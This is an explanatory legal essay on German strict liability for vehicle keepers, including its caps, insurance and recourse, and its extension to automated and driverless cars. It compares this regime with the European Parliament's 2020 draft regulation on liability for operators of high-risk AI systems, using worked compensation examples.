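# German vehicle-keeper liability as a model for the liability of AI operators

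## How German law makes vehicle keepers liable without fault

Under German law, whoever keeps a motor vehicle must pay for the deaths, injuries and property damage that its operation causes, even if nobody did anything wrong. This rule, called keeper liability (Halterhaftung), is in section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG), which goes back to an act of May 1909. Another statute requires the keeper to carry insurance, so in practice an insurer usually pays. Keeper liability entered the debate about artificial intelligence in October 2020, when the European Parliament proposed a liability rule for operators of high-risk AI systems and compared them to car owners.

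### Fault and strict liability

German law ordinarily bases liability for accidents on fault. Under section 823 of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch), victims can claim damages from a person who harmed them carelessly or on purpose, and they normally have to prove the carelessness. If a van driver brakes as promptly as anyone could and still hits a cyclist who also did nothing wrong, the cyclist bears the whole loss under a pure fault rule.

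Strict liability does not depend on fault. The defendant must pay because the harm came from a source of danger for which the law holds him responsible, even if he can prove that he took every precaution. German lawyers call this Gefährdungshaftung, roughly "liability for endangerment".

One justification for liability without fault is fairness to the people whom traffic endangers. Pedestrians cannot opt out of this danger, and some accidents will happen however well everyone drives. Magnus (2019), in *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany*, reports 3,275 deaths and 396,018 injuries on German roads in 2018 and observes that German society accepts such numbers for the sake of general mobility. Since keepers benefit from that mobility, it seems unfair to leave an injured cyclist to bear the loss.

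Another argument for strict liability is that it makes keepers weigh the full cost of the risk when they decide whether to drive at all. Under a fault rule, a careful keeper owes nothing for accidents that care cannot prevent, so he can ignore them when making that decision. If a delivery run earns a firm 10 euros but causes other people an average of 12 euros of harm even with perfect driving, the firm still gains by making the run. Under strict liability, it expects to owe the 12 euros, so it does not make the run. German law only approximates this incentive, because it caps what the keeper owes and lets an insurer pay.

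### The keeper and the operation of the vehicle

The claim under section 7 needs a keeper, a vehicle in operation, and a death, an injury or damage to property that results.

Magnus, following the Federal Court of Justice, defines the keeper as the person who generally uses the car in their own interest, benefits from it, and can determine when and by whom it is used. The keeper is usually the owner but need not be. If a firm leases a van for several years and sends its staff out in it, the keeper is the firm, not the leasing bank that merely holds the title or the employee who drives for the firm's benefit and on its instructions. The definition requires both benefit and control. Both matter for the incentive argument, because only someone who gains from the trips and can cancel them is in a position to weigh that gain when deciding whether a trip should go ahead.

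*StVG-Schema* (Bezzenberger, 2007), an outline for law students, divides "operation" into two requirements: the vehicle must be in operation, and the injury must be an expression of its operation risk (Betriebsgefahr), the danger that a vehicle creates merely by being in operation. If two motorists get out after a near miss and one punches the other, the injury has little to do with the danger of motor vehicles, even though the quarrel would not have happened without the cars. A vehicle need not be moving to be in operation. In one case in Magnus's article, a storm blew a parked trailer into a parked car, and the court still refused to excuse the defendant.

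Several losses fall outside the rule. Section 7 covers only harm to people and property, so a shopkeeper who loses a day's business because a wreck blocks the street has no claim under it. Section 8 excludes harm caused by conventional vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour on level ground, damage to cargo (except what passengers wear or carry with them), and injury to anyone who was active in operating the vehicle at the time. A driver therefore has no claim under section 7 against the keeper of the car he was driving, but his passengers can claim. A commercial carrier may not use a contract to exclude or limit its liability for its passengers' death or injury.

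### Why a mechanical failure is no excuse

The keeper's one general defence is force majeure (höhere Gewalt). Bezzenberger writes that the event must be completely foreign to the operation of the vehicle and impossible to foresee or prevent through human insight and experience. Magnus's examples are a bolt of lightning, an avalanche in a region where nobody would expect one, and an intentional crime by a third party. He adds that the accident must have been unavoidable even for an extremely experienced driver taking the utmost care.

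Courts accept the defence very rarely. In the trailer case, the storm was severe and was an external event, but the media had warned of it the day before, which counted heavily against the defendant.

A mechanical failure cannot meet the first condition. Brakes, tyres and steering are parts of the vehicle, so their failure falls within its operation risk, even if the keeper had the vehicle serviced on time and no inspection could have found the defect. Magnus says that malfunctions in automated systems never amount to force majeure because they are internal to the vehicle, and the same reasoning applies to a brake hose. As an example of an intentional crime, he cites a Federal Court of Justice case in which a third party deliberately cut a brake line. The effect on a pedestrian may be the same as in a mechanical failure, but the cause in that case lay outside the vehicle.

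Keepers have a somewhat easier defence against each other. When two vehicles collide, section 17 exempts a keeper from liability if the accident was an "unavoidable event", meaning that keeper and driver both took every care the circumstances required. Magnus calls the difference from force majeure minimal. On Bezzenberger's test it looks larger. Another motorist's mistake is an everyday event in traffic and so hardly foreign to the operation of a car, yet even an ideal driver may be unable to avoid it. Section 17 explicitly withholds this defence too where the accident stems from a defect in the vehicle's condition or a failure of its equipment, so the keeper bears the technical risk even under this more lenient rule.

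The rule presumably exists because the keeper chose the vehicle, decides how well to maintain it and can insure it. A pedestrian cannot inspect the van and has no dealings with the people who built or serviced it. If a defect excused the keeper, the victim would have to find out which component failed and whose mistake that was, and would bear the loss if nobody was at fault.

### Other people's conduct

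Under section 7(3), a person who uses the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, such as a thief or joyrider, is liable instead of the keeper. The keeper stays liable as well if his own fault made the use possible, for instance by leaving the key in an unlocked car. This is one of the few points where fault affects his liability under the Act. The exception for unauthorised use does not cover people to whom the keeper entrusted the vehicle or whom he employs to operate it, so a firm remains liable when its driver takes the van on a private detour.

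The victim's own carelessness reduces the claim, so a pedestrian who steps out without looking may recover only part of the loss. Section 9 applies the Civil Code's general rule on contributory negligence. When property is damaged, it also treats the fault of whoever had actual control of the property as the victim's own.

A motorist can lose part of a claim without having been careless, because the operation risk of their own vehicle counts against them. According to Magnus, that risk depends mainly on the vehicle's type, size and weight, so a large truck generally carries more of it than a small car. If two comparable conventional cars contribute to an accident in the same way, the starting point is to split liability evenly. Pedestrians carry no operation risk, so only their own fault can count against them.

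Section 18 makes the driver separately liable for the same kinds of harm, unless he shows that the damage was not caused by his fault. Fault is presumed, so the victim need not prove that the driver was careless. This is stricter than ordinary liability under section 823, where the victim must prove fault, but more lenient than the keeper's liability, which applies even if the keeper proves he took care. If the brakes failed without warning, for example, the driver may be able to clear himself, but the keeper who sent him out remains liable.

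### The cap, and four injured pedestrians

Under the Act, an injured person can claim medical costs, lost earnings, the cost of additional needs and reasonable compensation for pain and suffering. If the victim dies, the liable person also owes funeral costs, maintenance for dependants and a sum for the grief of those closest to the victim. The claimant must report the accident to the liable person within two months of learning of the damage and who is liable. A claimant who misses this deadline loses these rights, unless the delay was not the claimant's fault or the liable person had already heard of the accident.

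The Act caps the keeper's liability, which Magnus describes as a trade-off for the protection that victims receive from liability without proof of fault. Section 12 sets the ordinary limits at 5 million euros per event for death and injury and 1 million for property damage, according to the consolidated text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry), which includes amendments up to May 2026. The limits are the same in the ministry's English translation, *Road Traffic Act* (2003), which includes amendments up to July 2021. Both limits double for automated driving. For carriers of dangerous goods, the limit for injuries is 10 million if the cargo's dangerous properties cause the harm. Keepers of armoured tracked vehicles have no cap.

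The limit applies to the event as a whole, however many people it injures. Take a conventional van whose brakes fail on a hill. It hits four pedestrians, none of them careless, and each has 1.5 million euros in medical costs and lost earnings. The keeper is liable to all four without proof of fault, and the failed brakes give him no defence. Their losses come to 6 million euros, which is 1 million over the cap. Section 12(2) then shrinks every claim in the same proportion:

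1.5 million × (5 million ÷ 6 million) = 1.25 million euros each.

Each pedestrian's compensation falls 250,000 euros short of the loss. The Act provides for future losses to be paid as an annuity, but paying the lost earnings this way does not avoid the limit, because the annuity's capital value counts towards it.

Each pedestrian's share is proportional to his claim. If one had lost 3 million euros and the other three 1 million each, the first would receive 2.5 million and the others about 833,000 each. Contributory negligence also changes the shares. If each had lost 1.5 million but one was a quarter to blame for his own injuries, the keeper would owe him 1.125 million before the cap. The claims would then total 5.625 million, so the cap would reduce each by a smaller proportion. He would receive 1 million euros and the other three about 1.33 million each.

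To recover the missing 250,000 euros, the pedestrians have to claim under a law other than the Road Traffic Act. Section 16 of the Act preserves liability under other federal law, and section 823 of the Civil Code has no such cap, but it requires them to prove fault. They might show that the keeper skipped a brake inspection, or that the driver carried on after the pedal went soft. Section 18 of the Road Traffic Act presumes that the driver was at fault, but the same cap applies to claims under that section. If the keeper maintained the brakes properly and they gave no warning, there is no fault to prove, and the victims bear the last million themselves unless they have a claim against the manufacturer.

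### Insurance and recourse

A claimant entitled to 1.25 million euros can recover little from a keeper who cannot pay. The Compulsory Insurance Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz über die Pflichtversicherung für Kraftfahrzeughalter*, 1965) therefore requires every keeper of a vehicle based in Germany, with limited exceptions, to take out and maintain liability insurance. The policy must cover the keeper, the owner and the driver. Using an uninsured vehicle is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. Licensed motor insurers must offer the compulsory cover and may reject an application only on narrow grounds, such as having cancelled an earlier contract with the applicant for unpaid premiums.

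The minimum insurance cover per event is now 7.5 million euros for injury, 1.3 million for property damage and 50,000 for purely financial loss. The property minimum was 1.22 million when Magnus wrote in 2019. Most German policies provide well over the minimum, according to the FIM-Portal, the German public administration's repository of standardised information on public services.

For conventional vehicles, the compulsory cover is thus larger than the capped liability. In the van case, the pedestrians' losses of 6 million euros are within the 7.5 million insured, and the policy includes liability based on fault. But the insurer has to pay the million above the cap only if the victims prove that the keeper or the driver was careless.

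Section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act lets victims claim directly from the insurer without pursuing the keeper first. The insurer must respond within three months. If liability is undisputed and the victim has put a figure on the loss, it must make a reasoned offer; otherwise, it must give a reasoned reply to the claim. If the offer is late, the insurer owes interest. Public bodies exempt from the duty to insure must cover claims much as an insurer would. The state of Bavaria, which covers its own vehicles, also accepts direct claims and pays up to 15 million euros.

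Insurance also changes the incentive argument, because the keeper of the van pays an annual premium instead of 5 million euros after the accident. Insurers issue certificates of past claims and use them to set premiums and discounts, so a keeper whose vans repeatedly hit people can expect to pay more. This preserves some of the pressure to drive less or buy safer vehicles, but premiums are based on averages, so one more delivery run will seldom change what a firm pays.

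Once the keeper's insurer has paid, it can seek recourse from the manufacturer if a product defect caused or contributed to the accident. Magnus explains that victims usually do not claim against manufacturers, because the keeper is liable for any internal defect, whereas a manufacturer can argue that the defect was not there when the vehicle went on the market, or that the science of the time could not have revealed it (a development risk). An insurer seeking recourse faces the same defences, but it is better equipped than an injured pedestrian to commission an engineer's report and sustain a long dispute. If the brake hose was defective when it left the factory, the manufacturer or, more often, its insurer may end up paying some or all of the 5 million euros. If the hose simply wore out, the keeper's insurer bears the cost.

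## Keeper liability when the car drives itself

Germany amended the Road Traffic Act in 2017 and 2021 to allow cars that drive themselves, and both times it kept the keeper's strict liability. If driving software steers a van into a pedestrian, the keeper owes compensation just as he would if the brakes had failed. The amendments changed the amount a keeper can owe and the role of the driver, whom the 2021 amendment made unnecessary.

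### From an inattentive driver to no driver

The 2017 amendment lets a driver hand over to what the Act calls a "highly or fully automated" driving function. The name is misleading because the car still needs a driver. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explain in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that the term covers only Level 3 on the six-level scale of the engineering association SAE International. At Level 3, the system steers, accelerates and brakes by itself in certain situations, such as motorway traffic. When it reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, usually with a few seconds' notice. Until then, the driver may turn his attention away from the road, but he must stay alert enough to respond to the signal or to obvious signs that conditions no longer suit the system.

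The Act treats whoever activates the function as the driver, so section 18 still presumes that this person was at fault in an accident. Magnus expects courts to excuse the driver only if an unforeseeable malfunction was the cause, for instance if the system failed to give a warning in time. He thinks courts may well blame a driver who looked away, even though the Act allows drivers to look away, if paying attention would have prevented the crash.

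The 2021 amendment covers Level 4, at which the vehicle needs no driver. The vehicle may travel only in a "defined operating area", meaning public roads that the state authority has approved for it. If it cannot continue without breaking traffic law, it must stop in the safest place it can reach and switch on its hazard lights. A technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht) must then be able to approve a manoeuvre the system proposes, and must be able to switch off the driving function at any time. The supervisor must be human but may work remotely and need not watch the vehicle constantly. According to *In pole position*, by the law firm Ashurst, the job requires a technician's certificate or a degree in a field such as mechanical engineering, plus special training on the vehicle and a driving licence.

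The supervisor does not count as a driver, so the presumption of fault in section 18 does not apply. Victims can claim against the supervisor only under section 823 of the Civil Code, by proving a careless breach of duty. Ashurst points out that they lose a second person to claim from. This loss is limited because the same cap and insurance policy applied to both driver and keeper. The keeper's policy must now also cover the supervisor.

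The keeper has more duties than before. He must maintain the driving system, check the vehicle before it sets out, inspect it thoroughly every 90 days and store data about accidents and near misses. These duties could matter in a very large accident because, according to the parliament's research service, a keeper who breaches them may also be liable under section 823, which has no cap.

### The doubled caps and the four pedestrians

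The 2017 amendment doubled the liability caps for harm caused by the automated driving function, to 10 million euros for death and injury and 2 million euros for property damage. The same limits now apply to driverless vehicles. Magnus reports that the legislature justified the increase by the lack of experience with accidents involving automated cars. He adds that a fully automated car might injure many more people than a conventional one before anyone could stop it, and that the first victims of a new technology should not have to bear its unforeseen costs.

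Suppose the van on the hill is driverless and its software fails to recognise the four pedestrians. Each again loses 1.5 million euros. Their combined loss of 6 million is now below the cap, so the keeper owes each the full 1.5 million, compared with 1.25 million when the brakes of the conventional van failed. The pedestrians do not have to prove that the programmer, the supervisor or the keeper was careless. Even a minimum insurance policy covers the whole sum, since its limit for injury is 7.5 million euros.

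If the van hit six people with the same losses, the keeper would owe 9 million euros. This is still within the cap, but a minimum policy would leave 1.5 million uninsured. The victims would have to recover that from the keeper, who might not have it. Magnus identified this gap in 2019 and was surprised that the legislature had raised the caps without raising the minimum cover.

The gap remains because the minimum cover for injury has not changed since he wrote, and the minimum for property damage has risen only slightly and is still well below the cap of 2 million euros. The 2021 amendment required the policy to cover the supervisor too, but Ashurst notes that it did not define the extent of that cover. Most German policies far exceed the minimum, so the gap mainly affects keepers who buy only the insurance the law requires.

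Automation might also change how two keepers share the loss after a collision. Magnus describes a proposal to replace the usual even split when an automated car collides with a comparable conventional one. The automated car's keeper would bear 60 per cent, on the grounds that people expect automated vehicles to drive more safely. Magnus objects that keepers should not pay a larger share if these vehicles do reduce accidents. He would accept a larger share only if the automated car posed a higher risk in the particular situation.

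### The dispute over control

Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, argues that software moves control from the user to the manufacturer, and that liability should move with it. A taxi firm can tell its human drivers to slow down near schools and dismiss those who do not, but the keeper of a driverless taxi cannot rewrite its software. Once the keeper has carried out every inspection and installed every update, the remaining accidents depend largely on how the manufacturer designed and tested the system. The book *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (2025) likewise questions whether the present division of liability is still justified when the keeper lacks control over the vehicle.

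Magnus considers the existing scheme sufficient for cars that still have a driver, because the keeper's insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer. He expected driverless cars to need further rules, but the legislature kept the same scheme for them in 2021. In *The Future of Motor Liability and Insurance for Automated and Autonomous Driving*, Armbrüster also sees no fundamental shift from motor liability to product liability, because Europe already has a well-developed system of compulsory motor insurance.

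Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "control". Wagner's argument is about control over how the vehicle moves, which keeper liability has never required. A delivery firm is liable for its employee's driving and for hidden brake defects. It controls whether the van goes out, and it profits from the trip. A company that sends out driverless taxis to earn fares likewise chooses to run the risk and benefits from it, even though it cannot influence what the car does at the next junction.

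The rule that a thief is normally liable instead of the keeper supports this reading, because the thief has taken over the decision to use the vehicle. The law firm CMS, in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, applies the same rule to cyberattacks. If a hacker takes over a car and the keeper was not negligent, the keeper is generally not liable, even if the car was already on the road. The Act requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against such attacks, and victims may have a claim against the manufacturer, but only if it failed to do so. They are therefore in a weaker position than victims of an ordinary software error.

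Keeper liability thus still has a sound basis when the car drives itself. Wagner's argument is stronger on who should ultimately bear the cost. Liability encourages the keeper to consider whether a trip is worth its risk, but it cannot encourage better software unless the cost of accidents reaches the manufacturer. Lohmann (2016), in *Liability Issues Concerning Self-Driving Vehicles*, separates the two questions, treating strict keeper liability as a workable basis for compensating victims while recognising that accidents caused by the system still raise the question of the manufacturer's liability.

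### Whether recourse reaches the manufacturer

Magnus's scheme relies on recourse to pass that cost on to the manufacturer, but the research service reports that recourse often fails. Insurers have to prove a specific breach of duty in a highly complex system, with limited access to its data, and even successful claims can take a long time. The keeper has to store accident data, but it is unclear to what extent data protection law lets insurers see it.

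Insurers may also have little reason to try. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, a study of the German system, points out that insurers may lack the engineering knowledge, and that market-wide recourse would erode their business model. Presumably, if manufacturers bore the cost of most accidents, keepers would need less motor insurance. The study proposes removing some of the exclusions in product liability law and making defects easier to prove. The revised EU Product Liability Directive partly does this.

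The cost of proving a defect can weaken a manufacturer's incentive to correct it. Suppose a software fault causes 100 minor accidents a year, each costing 20,000 euros, and the manufacturer could correct it for 500,000 euros. The correction would prevent 2 million euros of harm every year. But an insurer that must spend 50,000 euros to prove the defect will not sue over a single accident. The keepers' insurers therefore pay the 2 million, and the manufacturer saves 500,000 euros by leaving the fault uncorrected.

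But if one insurer covers most of these cars, a single expert report might support all 100 claims, because the cars run the same software. Spending 50,000 euros to recover up to 2 million would then make sense. Recourse may therefore work better for a large insurer with many similar claims than for a small one with a few. It should also work better for catastrophic accidents, where one claim can justify the cost of an investigation.

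Manufacturers face some pressure even if insurers have no recourse against them. If one model crashes more often, insurers can charge more to cover it, and a fleet company may buy another model or demand that the manufacturer share the cost. This pressure is weaker than direct liability because it depends on insurers noticing the difference and on buyers having an alternative. Magnus's scheme protects victims well, but it gives manufacturers the right incentives only to the extent that insurers can recover from them.

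### Who keeps the driverless vehicles in 2026

German insurers have had few opportunities to test recourse on driverless vehicles. Ashurst reports that in August 2022 the federal government said it should be judged in 2025 on whether automated driving had moved from pilot projects into everyday use. But in April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating approval. The service's account of failed recourse claims relies on a 2025 law journal article by Wern and Lenzen and contains no figures from insurers on how many such claims they bring or win.

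Private keepers of automated cars are probably rare too. Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold Level 3 systems as an option for about 6,000 euros, but both announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them, reportedly because of high costs and low demand.

Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, explains that a commercial driverless taxi service in Germany needs approval for the vehicle and its operating area, registration for road traffic and a passenger transport licence. He counts more than 8,000 robotaxis in commercial use in over 20 cities in countries such as the United States and China, whereas German projects are still mostly tests and pilots.

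In July 2026 Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia began offering free rides in Hamburg to residents who had registered in advance. The service started with up to five self-driving vans, each with a safety monitor on board (Popa, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, 2026). The Chinese company Momenta received a permit to test Level 4 vehicles throughout Germany (Huang, *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany*, 2026). Waymo, Google's sister company, plans to open a driverless service to the public in Munich by the end of 2027 (WinFuture, *Waymo bestätigt Expansion nach München*, 2026).

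In most of these tests, the keeper and the developer appear to be the same company. The Federal Motor Transport Authority has approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and the research service says that the permit holders are mainly large manufacturers and start-ups. Under section 1i of the Road Traffic Act, the authority grants these permits on the keeper's application, so the permit holders should also be the keepers. A company that tests its own software on its own vehicles is strictly liable for the accidents they cause, and nobody has to prove a defect. Its insurer pays, but the company has a direct interest in avoiding claims and higher premiums.

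In public transport, by contrast, regional transport companies usually run the pilot projects with driverless buses and shuttles, often together with universities. About 15 of these projects are under way in German cities. If a transport company is the keeper of a shuttle that runs on another firm's software, its insurer must first pay for damage caused by a software error and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

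## The European Parliament's 2020 proposal for operators of AI systems

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament asked for an EU law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems pay for harm without proof of fault, much as Germany makes vehicle keepers pay. Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) consists of a resolution and a complete draft regulation. It bases liability on the operator's control over a risk, which it compares to a car owner's control. According to Parliament's summary, 626 members voted for it, 25 voted against and 40 abstained.

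Parliament could not turn this draft into law by itself, because in general only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament request a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons.

### From the expert group to the vote

The idea of an "operator" came from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission had set up in 2018. Wendehorst explains in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the group had two formations and only the one on new technologies, whose members were mainly academics, published a report.

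The experts debated at length whether manufacturers or keepers should bear strict liability for technologies such as self-driving cars. Their arguments resembled those in the German dispute over control, but they added that keepers would pay for the manufacturer's insurance anyway, through the purchase price. The group preferred "operator" to "keeper" because the term is more flexible. It proposed to hold the operator liable, meaning the person who controls the risk of the technology and benefits from its operation.

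Often more than one person fits that description. The frontend operator primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, while the backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. When someone takes their own self-driving car shopping, they are the frontend operator, and the company that keeps updating the car's maps and software is the backend operator. In a driverless taxi service, one company may be both. The group wanted strict liability to fall on whichever operator had more control over the risk, and preferred that legislation specify in advance which operator that was.

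It reserved strict liability for technologies that threaten significant harm comparable to dangers already subject to such liability, and did not regard novelty as a reason to impose it. For the time being, this meant mainly vehicles, drones and similar machines moving in public spaces. A surgical robot would usually not qualify, because it endangers few people and the patients have contractual claims.

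Parliament's text began as Axel Voss's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a draft report to the Legal Affairs Committee dated 4 May. Voss, a German Christian Democrat, made only the "deployer" liable, meaning the person who decides on the system's use, benefits from it and controls its risk. He left backend operators to product liability. In his view, the law's one important gap concerned people injured by an AI system in a public place, who usually have no contract with the deployer and would struggle to prove fault. He compared the deployer to the owner of "a car or a pet", who likewise controls something that endangers the public at random.

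### Strict liability for some systems, presumed fault for the rest

The adopted text calls an AI system high-risk if its autonomous operation has a significant potential to cause harm that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. (The EU AI Act of 2024 defines the term differently.) Strict liability applies only if the system is also listed in an annex to the proposed regulation. Its operator must then pay even if he took every care, and cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. His only general defence is force majeure. He must also carry insurance that covers the amounts he could owe.

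For all other AI systems, liability depends on fault, but the operator has to prove that he was not at fault. He can show that someone activated the system without his knowledge despite reasonable precautions, or that he chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed the updates. If a shop's cleaning robot trips a customer, the shop owes nothing if it can prove that it took all four of these steps. National law determines how much a liable operator has to pay. This second tier is closer to the German driver's liability under section 18 than to the keeper's.

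The two tiers are inconsistent when someone tampers with a system. The operator of an ordinary system must pay for harm caused by a hacker who can't be traced or has no money, even if the operator took every precaution. The strict tier has no such rule, and neither text defines force majeure. If courts treated a deliberate attack as force majeure, as German law can, the operator of a driverless van might escape liability where the shop with the cleaning robot could not.

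### How much came from German law

Neither Voss's draft nor the adopted text mentions German law, but both resemble the Road Traffic Act closely.

| | Road Traffic Act | Draft of May 2020 | Adopted text of October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is strictly liable | Keeper, who benefits from the vehicle and decides on its use | Deployer, who decides on the use, controls the risk and benefits | Frontend operator, who has a degree of control over the risk and benefits; some backend operators |
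| General defence | Force majeure | Force majeure | Force majeure |
| Cap for death and injury | €5 million per event; €10 million for automated driving | €10 million per operation | €2 million, either per operation or per person |
| Cap for property damage | €1 million per event; €2 million for automated driving | €2 million per operation | €1 million, with the same ambiguity; also covers some immaterial harm |
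| If claims exceed the cap | All shrink in proportion | All shrink in proportion | All shrink in proportion |
| Compensation after a death | Treatment, lost earnings and extra needs before death; funeral; maintenance for dependants; money for grief | The same, without money for grief | The same as the draft |
| Victim's own fault | Reduces the claim | Reduces it; no claim if the victim was solely or predominantly responsible | Reduces it; no claim if the victim was solely to blame |

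The wording is the best evidence of a German source. Article 6 of both European texts follows section 10 of the German Act almost clause by clause, including maintenance for a child conceived but not yet born when the accident happened. Voss's draft awards funeral costs to "the party who is responsible for defraying those expenses". The Bundesministerium der Justiz's English translation of the Act uses the same phrase, with "these" instead of "those".

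Voss also borrowed from outside the Road Traffic Act. When one deployer has paid the victim and claims a share from the others, the draft calls this an "adjustment of advancements". The same odd expression appears in the translated Road Traffic Act, and the translation *Division 7. More than one obligor and obligee* gives section 426 of the German Civil Code the heading "Duty to adjust advancements". The draft's rule that the debtors owe equal shares "unless otherwise determined" also matches section 426. The drafters presumably used English versions of both statutes.

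Voss's caps are the same as the doubled German caps for automated driving. His only explanation for the figures was an argument that they could be well below the cap for product liability, because a single operation of an AI system does less harm than a whole product line with the same defect.

Other parallels are weak evidence of German influence. The expert group found strict liability for motor vehicles in many but not all member states, and noted that caps often accompany strict liability. Motor insurance is compulsory throughout the EU under a 2009 directive, which both texts cite as a precedent for their insurance duty. The combination of control and benefit resembles the German definition of the keeper, but Voss could have taken it from the expert group, which had found the term "keeper" unhelpful. The caps and much of the detailed drafting therefore seem to come from German law, while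 the basic idea was more widely European.

### The pet goes and the backend operator comes in

Parliament kept the car from Voss's comparison but dropped the pet, without giving a reason. The car was arguably the better model because the text also required insurance. A recital still mentions animals as one of the risks for which many countries impose strict liability.

Parliament's proposal would make backend operators liable alongside frontend operators. Each would be liable for the whole loss, so the victim could choose whom to claim from, whereas the expert group would have selected the operator with more control. An operator who paid could then recover from the others according to how much control each had. Voss's draft had divided the loss equally among the operators.

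The change achieves less than it seems to, because the regulation excludes backend operators whom the Product Liability Directive already covers. Suppose one company manufactures a driverless van and keeps updating its software, while a transport firm runs it. The manufacturer is both a backend operator and a producer, so a pedestrian claiming against it must prove a defect. A separate company that supplies navigation data might be strictly liable, although it probably has less influence on how the van drives. The manufacturer would be strictly liable as an operator only if it ran the van itself.

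The resolution also asked the Commission to extend the term "producer" to backend operators when it revised the directive, which would have left few, if any, of them under the new strict rule. Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the category of backend operator creates needless friction with product liability, and Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, finds that the proposal does not conclusively settle manufacturers' responsibility. Wagner's more basic objection, which he also raises in his argument about driverless cars, is that the proposal concentrates on users when it should concentrate on manufacturers. The draft regulation partly addresses this by allowing an operator who has fully compensated the victim to seek recourse from the producer of a defective system, but the operator then faces the same difficulties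 of proof as a German motor insurer.

### Four pedestrians and an ambiguous cap

Suppose that driverless vehicles are on the list and the driverless van again hits four pedestrians, who each lose 1.5 million euros in medical costs and earnings. Their total loss of 6 million is within Voss's cap of 10 million, so each recovers the full amount, as under the German Act.

In the adopted text, the cap for death and injury is only 2 million euros, and it is unclear whether the pedestrians have to share it. Voss had set a "maximum total amount" for harm to "one or several persons". Parliament removed those words from the first paragraph of Article 5 and referred to harm to "an affected person", which suggests a separate cap for each victim. A recital supports this reading by relating the cap to one person's harm. But the second paragraph of the article kept Voss's rule that if the combined compensation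 for several victims exceeds the "maximum total amounts" in the first paragraph, all their claims shrink in proportion.

If the pedestrians share the cap, they receive:

1.5 million × (2 million ÷ 6 million) = 500,000 euros each.

If the cap applies to each person separately, all four claims are below it and the operator owes the full 6 million.

A shared cap fits the article better, because a separate limit for each person would leave the second paragraph without a purpose, and under EU law a recital cannot override an article. But a limit per person explains the amendment better, since Parliament had little reason to delete "one or several persons" if it only wanted a lower total. Parliament may have intended a limit per person and forgotten to adapt the second paragraph. A shared cap would leave each pedestrian 750,000 euros worse off than the victims of the conventional German van whose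 brakes failed.

Article 6 refers to the property cap when it deals with compensation for injuries, and Voss's draft contains the same cross-reference. This is probably a mistake, since Article 5 expressly puts injuries under the higher cap.

### The empty list

Voss's annex listed five kinds of system: unmanned aircraft, vehicles at automation Levels 4 and 5, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous devices for cleaning public places. The entries for aircraft and vehicles referred to existing technical definitions. "Autonomous robots" was much vaguer and could have covered anything from a machine that lifts patients to a small household robot. Parliament deleted all five entries, leaving the annex empty. Until the Commission filled it, nobody would have been strictly liable under the regulation.

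Parliament involved the Commission because technology changes quickly and classifying it takes expertise. The Commission was to review the list at least every six months, with help from national experts, businesses, researchers and groups representing victims. Parliament's reasons support making the list easy to update, but they hardly explain why it had to start empty. The arrangement also raises a constitutional difficulty, because the EU treaties allow the Commission to amend only "non-essential elements" of a law in this way, and the choice of who must pay without fault looks essential. German keepers face no such uncertainty, because section 7 applies to motor vehicles in general, with only a few exceptions.

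The resolution proposed a safeguard for dangerous systems that the Commission had not yet assessed. If such a system repeatedly caused serious harm, its operator should be strictly liable, and a later decision to list the system should apply retroactively from the first serious incident. The articles of the draft regulation do not contain this rule. The rule would also have exposed operators to strict liability for accidents that happened before they were required to insure.

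According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, a study that Parliament published in July 2025 again recommended strict liability, this time for high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them. That rule would at least use an existing definition.

### Two systems for road accidents

If the Commission had listed driverless vehicles, a pedestrian hit by one would have claimed under the EU regulation, while a pedestrian hit by an ordinary car would have claimed under national traffic law. Wagner objects that the proposal splits national strict liability in this way. A collision between the two kinds of car could bring both systems into a single case.

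The victim of the driverless car might well have been worse off under the draft regulation. The draft takes precedence over national law where the two classify an AI system differently for strict liability. It preserves claims under several other bodies of law, including contract and product liability, but does not mention national traffic law or ordinary fault liability. An injured pedestrian in Germany could therefore have lost the claim capped at 10 million euros and perhaps also the uncapped claim under section 823. This is hard to reconcile with Parliament's principle that people deserve the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm.

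Parliament wanted uniform rules because differing national laws would fragment the EU market. Uniform rules would have helped victims in countries without strict liability for motor vehicles. The benefit to victims in countries that already had such liability is less clear.

Victims would also have lost compensation for pain and suffering, which German law grants. The draft regulation provides for medical costs, lost earnings and additional needs. Voss had excluded non-material harm, arguing that existing rules on matters such as discrimination and data protection dealt better with violations of personal rights. That may be true of a biased hiring decision, but it does not explain why a pedestrian should receive no compensation for chronic pain. Parliament added "significant immaterial harm", but only where it leads to a verifiable economic loss, so pain without such a loss would still have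 gone uncompensated. Parliament also asked the Commission to study national traditions before deciding whether to include immaterial harm at all.

The lower tier could have weakened existing protection too. The expert group notes that in France the keeper of a thing can be liable without fault. Under the draft regulation, operators of ordinary AI systems could escape liability by proving they took care. Wagner criticises the draft for forcing some member states to roll back more generous rules. A recital would have left stricter national laws in force, but the corresponding article does not repeat this exception.

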